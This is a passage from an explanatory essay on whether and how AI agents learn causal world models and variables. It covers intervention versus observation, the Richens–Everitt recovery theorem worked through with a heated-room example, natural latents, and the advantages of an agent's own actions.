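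An agent can learn from recordings how to experiment, but it still has to intervene to find out how a new system works. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that only observing the new graphs at test time was not enough. They also point out that passive data needn't be observational. A scientific paper reports the results of interventions, and those results are still interventional data for an agent that only reads them.

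The network didn't have to solve the two hardest problems in this reference, which are finding variables in pixels and deciding which action counts as which intervention. It received the five variables as five separate numbers, and each of its actions set one of them to a chosen value. In a further task that did use images, the agent could change an object's color, shape or texture with a magic wand and had to work out which of these features brought a reward. But the rewarded feature was one of those three, and the wand changed one feature at a time.

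Language helped in that task. During training, the agent also had to predict explanations, such as that an object was correct because its shape was unique. In a related test, the rewarded object in training was always unique in color, shape and texture, so the rewards did not indicate which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and the same held for the other features. The explanations gave them information that they would otherwise have needed a single-target intervention to get. An observer with a good teacher may therefore learn more than an agent that experiments on its own, although Lampinen and colleagues stress that active learning is often more effective.

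### Must a competent agent have a causal model?

Another argument is that if a trained agent copes with every change to its surroundings, it must have learned how they work. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this by showing how to recover a causal model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose a room is warm with probability 0.8 if the heater is on and 0.3 if it is off. An agent that can't see the room decides whether to bring a coat, and scores a point for a coat in a cold room or no coat in a warm one. An examiner announces how the room will change and watches whether the agent brings a coat.

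- First, the examiner forces the heater on with probability α and off otherwise. The room is then warm with probability 0.3 + 0.5α. A perfect agent stops bringing a coat when this reaches ½, at α = 0.4.
- Next, the examiner forces the heater on with probability β and otherwise forces the room to be cold. The chance of warmth is 0.8β, so the agent switches at β = 0.625.

The two switching points are enough to recover the agent's beliefs. The second gives 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 for a room with the heater on. Using that value, the first gives (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8)/0.6 = 0.3 for a room with the heater off. If the heater had no effect on the room, no value of α would have made the agent switch.

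The general theorem covers almost all decision problems of this kind. If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence its score. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its losses, and the recovered graph may omit weak arrows.

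This is a strong result about competence, but it gives little support to the idea that acting teaches an agent the causal variables. The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, a restriction that Richens and Everitt adopt to simplify the proofs and expect can be removed. More seriously, the variables and the agent's scoring rule are given from the start. The examiner describes every change in terms of those variables, and the test includes interventions on all of them, so it already assumes what counts as an intervention on each variable.

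The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent could acquire such competence. Richens and Everitt say that if the causal model can't be identified from the training data, no agent can learn it from that data, so none can be robust in the required sense. For example, an agent whose experience fits both temperature and a mixture of temperature and power will fail some of the tests.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds that the agent's competent responses imply the extracted model, and that the theorem doesn't show how, or whether, the agent represents it. Levine also asks whose variables the recovered model uses; in the proof, they are the examiner's. If one examiner described changes in terms of power and temperature and another in terms of power and weather, and the agent could cope with both sets of changes, the examiners could extract different graphs from it.

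Later work studies agents that do affect their surroundings. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the probabilities of moving from state to state can be worked out from its policy. This need not be true of an agent that cares only about the next step. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. The agent bets on how often an action will lead from one state to another. If the action will be tried 100 times, and the agent switches from betting on "more than k successes" to "at most k" at around k = 30, the probability is about 0.3. The error in this estimate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, apart from an amount that depends on how badly the agent bets.

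To give these probabilities a causal meaning, Nayebi has to assume that choosing an action is at least approximately equivalent to intervening on it. This assumption fails when something hidden affects both the choice and the outcome, like the tenant's weather forecast. Even when it holds, the probabilities generally don't determine how the parts of a state influence one another at the same moment. In a room filmed by a slow camera, an agent could correctly predict the next power and temperature after every action without knowing whether the causal arrow runs from power to temperature.

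### Shared variables without interventions

Two learners that make the same predictions can use different hidden variables, as the rival models of the heated room did. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be sure that its variable can be translated into the other's terms. Their answer involves no interventions. It needs two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ with two properties:

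- **Mediation.** Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Two distant portions of it have the same temperature, so we can learn the temperature from either one. Once we know it, we can't learn anything more about one portion from the details of the other.

If Λ has both properties, it is a function of any other latent variable that also makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Each observation determines Λ by itself, so Λ is part of what the two have in common, and whatever they have in common must pass through the other learner's variable. The converse is also true. The other learner can use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, because either one makes the two observations independent. A variable that is a function of whatever latent variable the other learner uses must therefore be a function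 of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone.

Suppose the camera now shows two corners of the heated room that are painted with the heat-sensitive paint but out of reach of the heater's glow. If each corner covers enough pixels to average out the noise, the temperature can be determined from either one, and given the temperature, the noise in the two corners is independent. Temperature is then at least approximately a natural latent. The mixture Z₂ + cZ₁ isn't, unless c = 0, because heater power can't be determined from either corner. This rules out the alternatives that remained however many windows were opened, without anyone touching the heater.

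The choice of corners makes this possible. If the glow lit both corners and each revealed power as well as temperature, the natural latent would be power and temperature together, and the learner could not separate them. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners agree on how to divide the observations and already make the same predictions about them. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, because some of what they share can't be read from either one alone. Where a natural latent exists, it doesn't supply causal arrows or predict what happens when somebody holds the temperature fixed. The criterion selects variables that different learners can share, whether or not an agent can conveniently act on them.

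### What the agent can arrange for itself

An agent has its own commands by default, while an onlooker has to record or infer them. The active kittens probably had this advantage. Knowing its commands lets a learner separate what it caused from what would have happened anyway. It also lets the learner sort its experience into groups that can stand in for the separate datasets in the theorems, although this doesn't ensure that each group corresponds to an intervention on a single variable.

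A second advantage is that an agent can vary its actions at random. If it saves the random draws, it can measure the actions' effects even if there are hidden causes, as in the air-conditioning examples.

An agent can also repeat one command in situations of its own choosing. Suppose a robot always sweeps its arm across the same part of a table. If the cup and saucer both stand there, every sweep moves both, and the robot can't separate their positions by comparing sweeps. If it first puts the saucer elsewhere, the same sweep moves only the cup. If it puts the cup elsewhere instead, the sweep moves only the saucer. One motor command has now produced two independent patterns of change. An observer has to wait until the objects happen to be arranged that way. The children who turned the glued beads on end did much the same as the robot, because they had noticed what they didn't know.

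These advantages tend to shrink as an agent gets better at its task. A skilled policy takes similar actions in similar states and keeps the world in a narrow range of conditions, as the trained arm did with its wrist. To keep learning the variables, an agent must also take actions that its task doesn't require.
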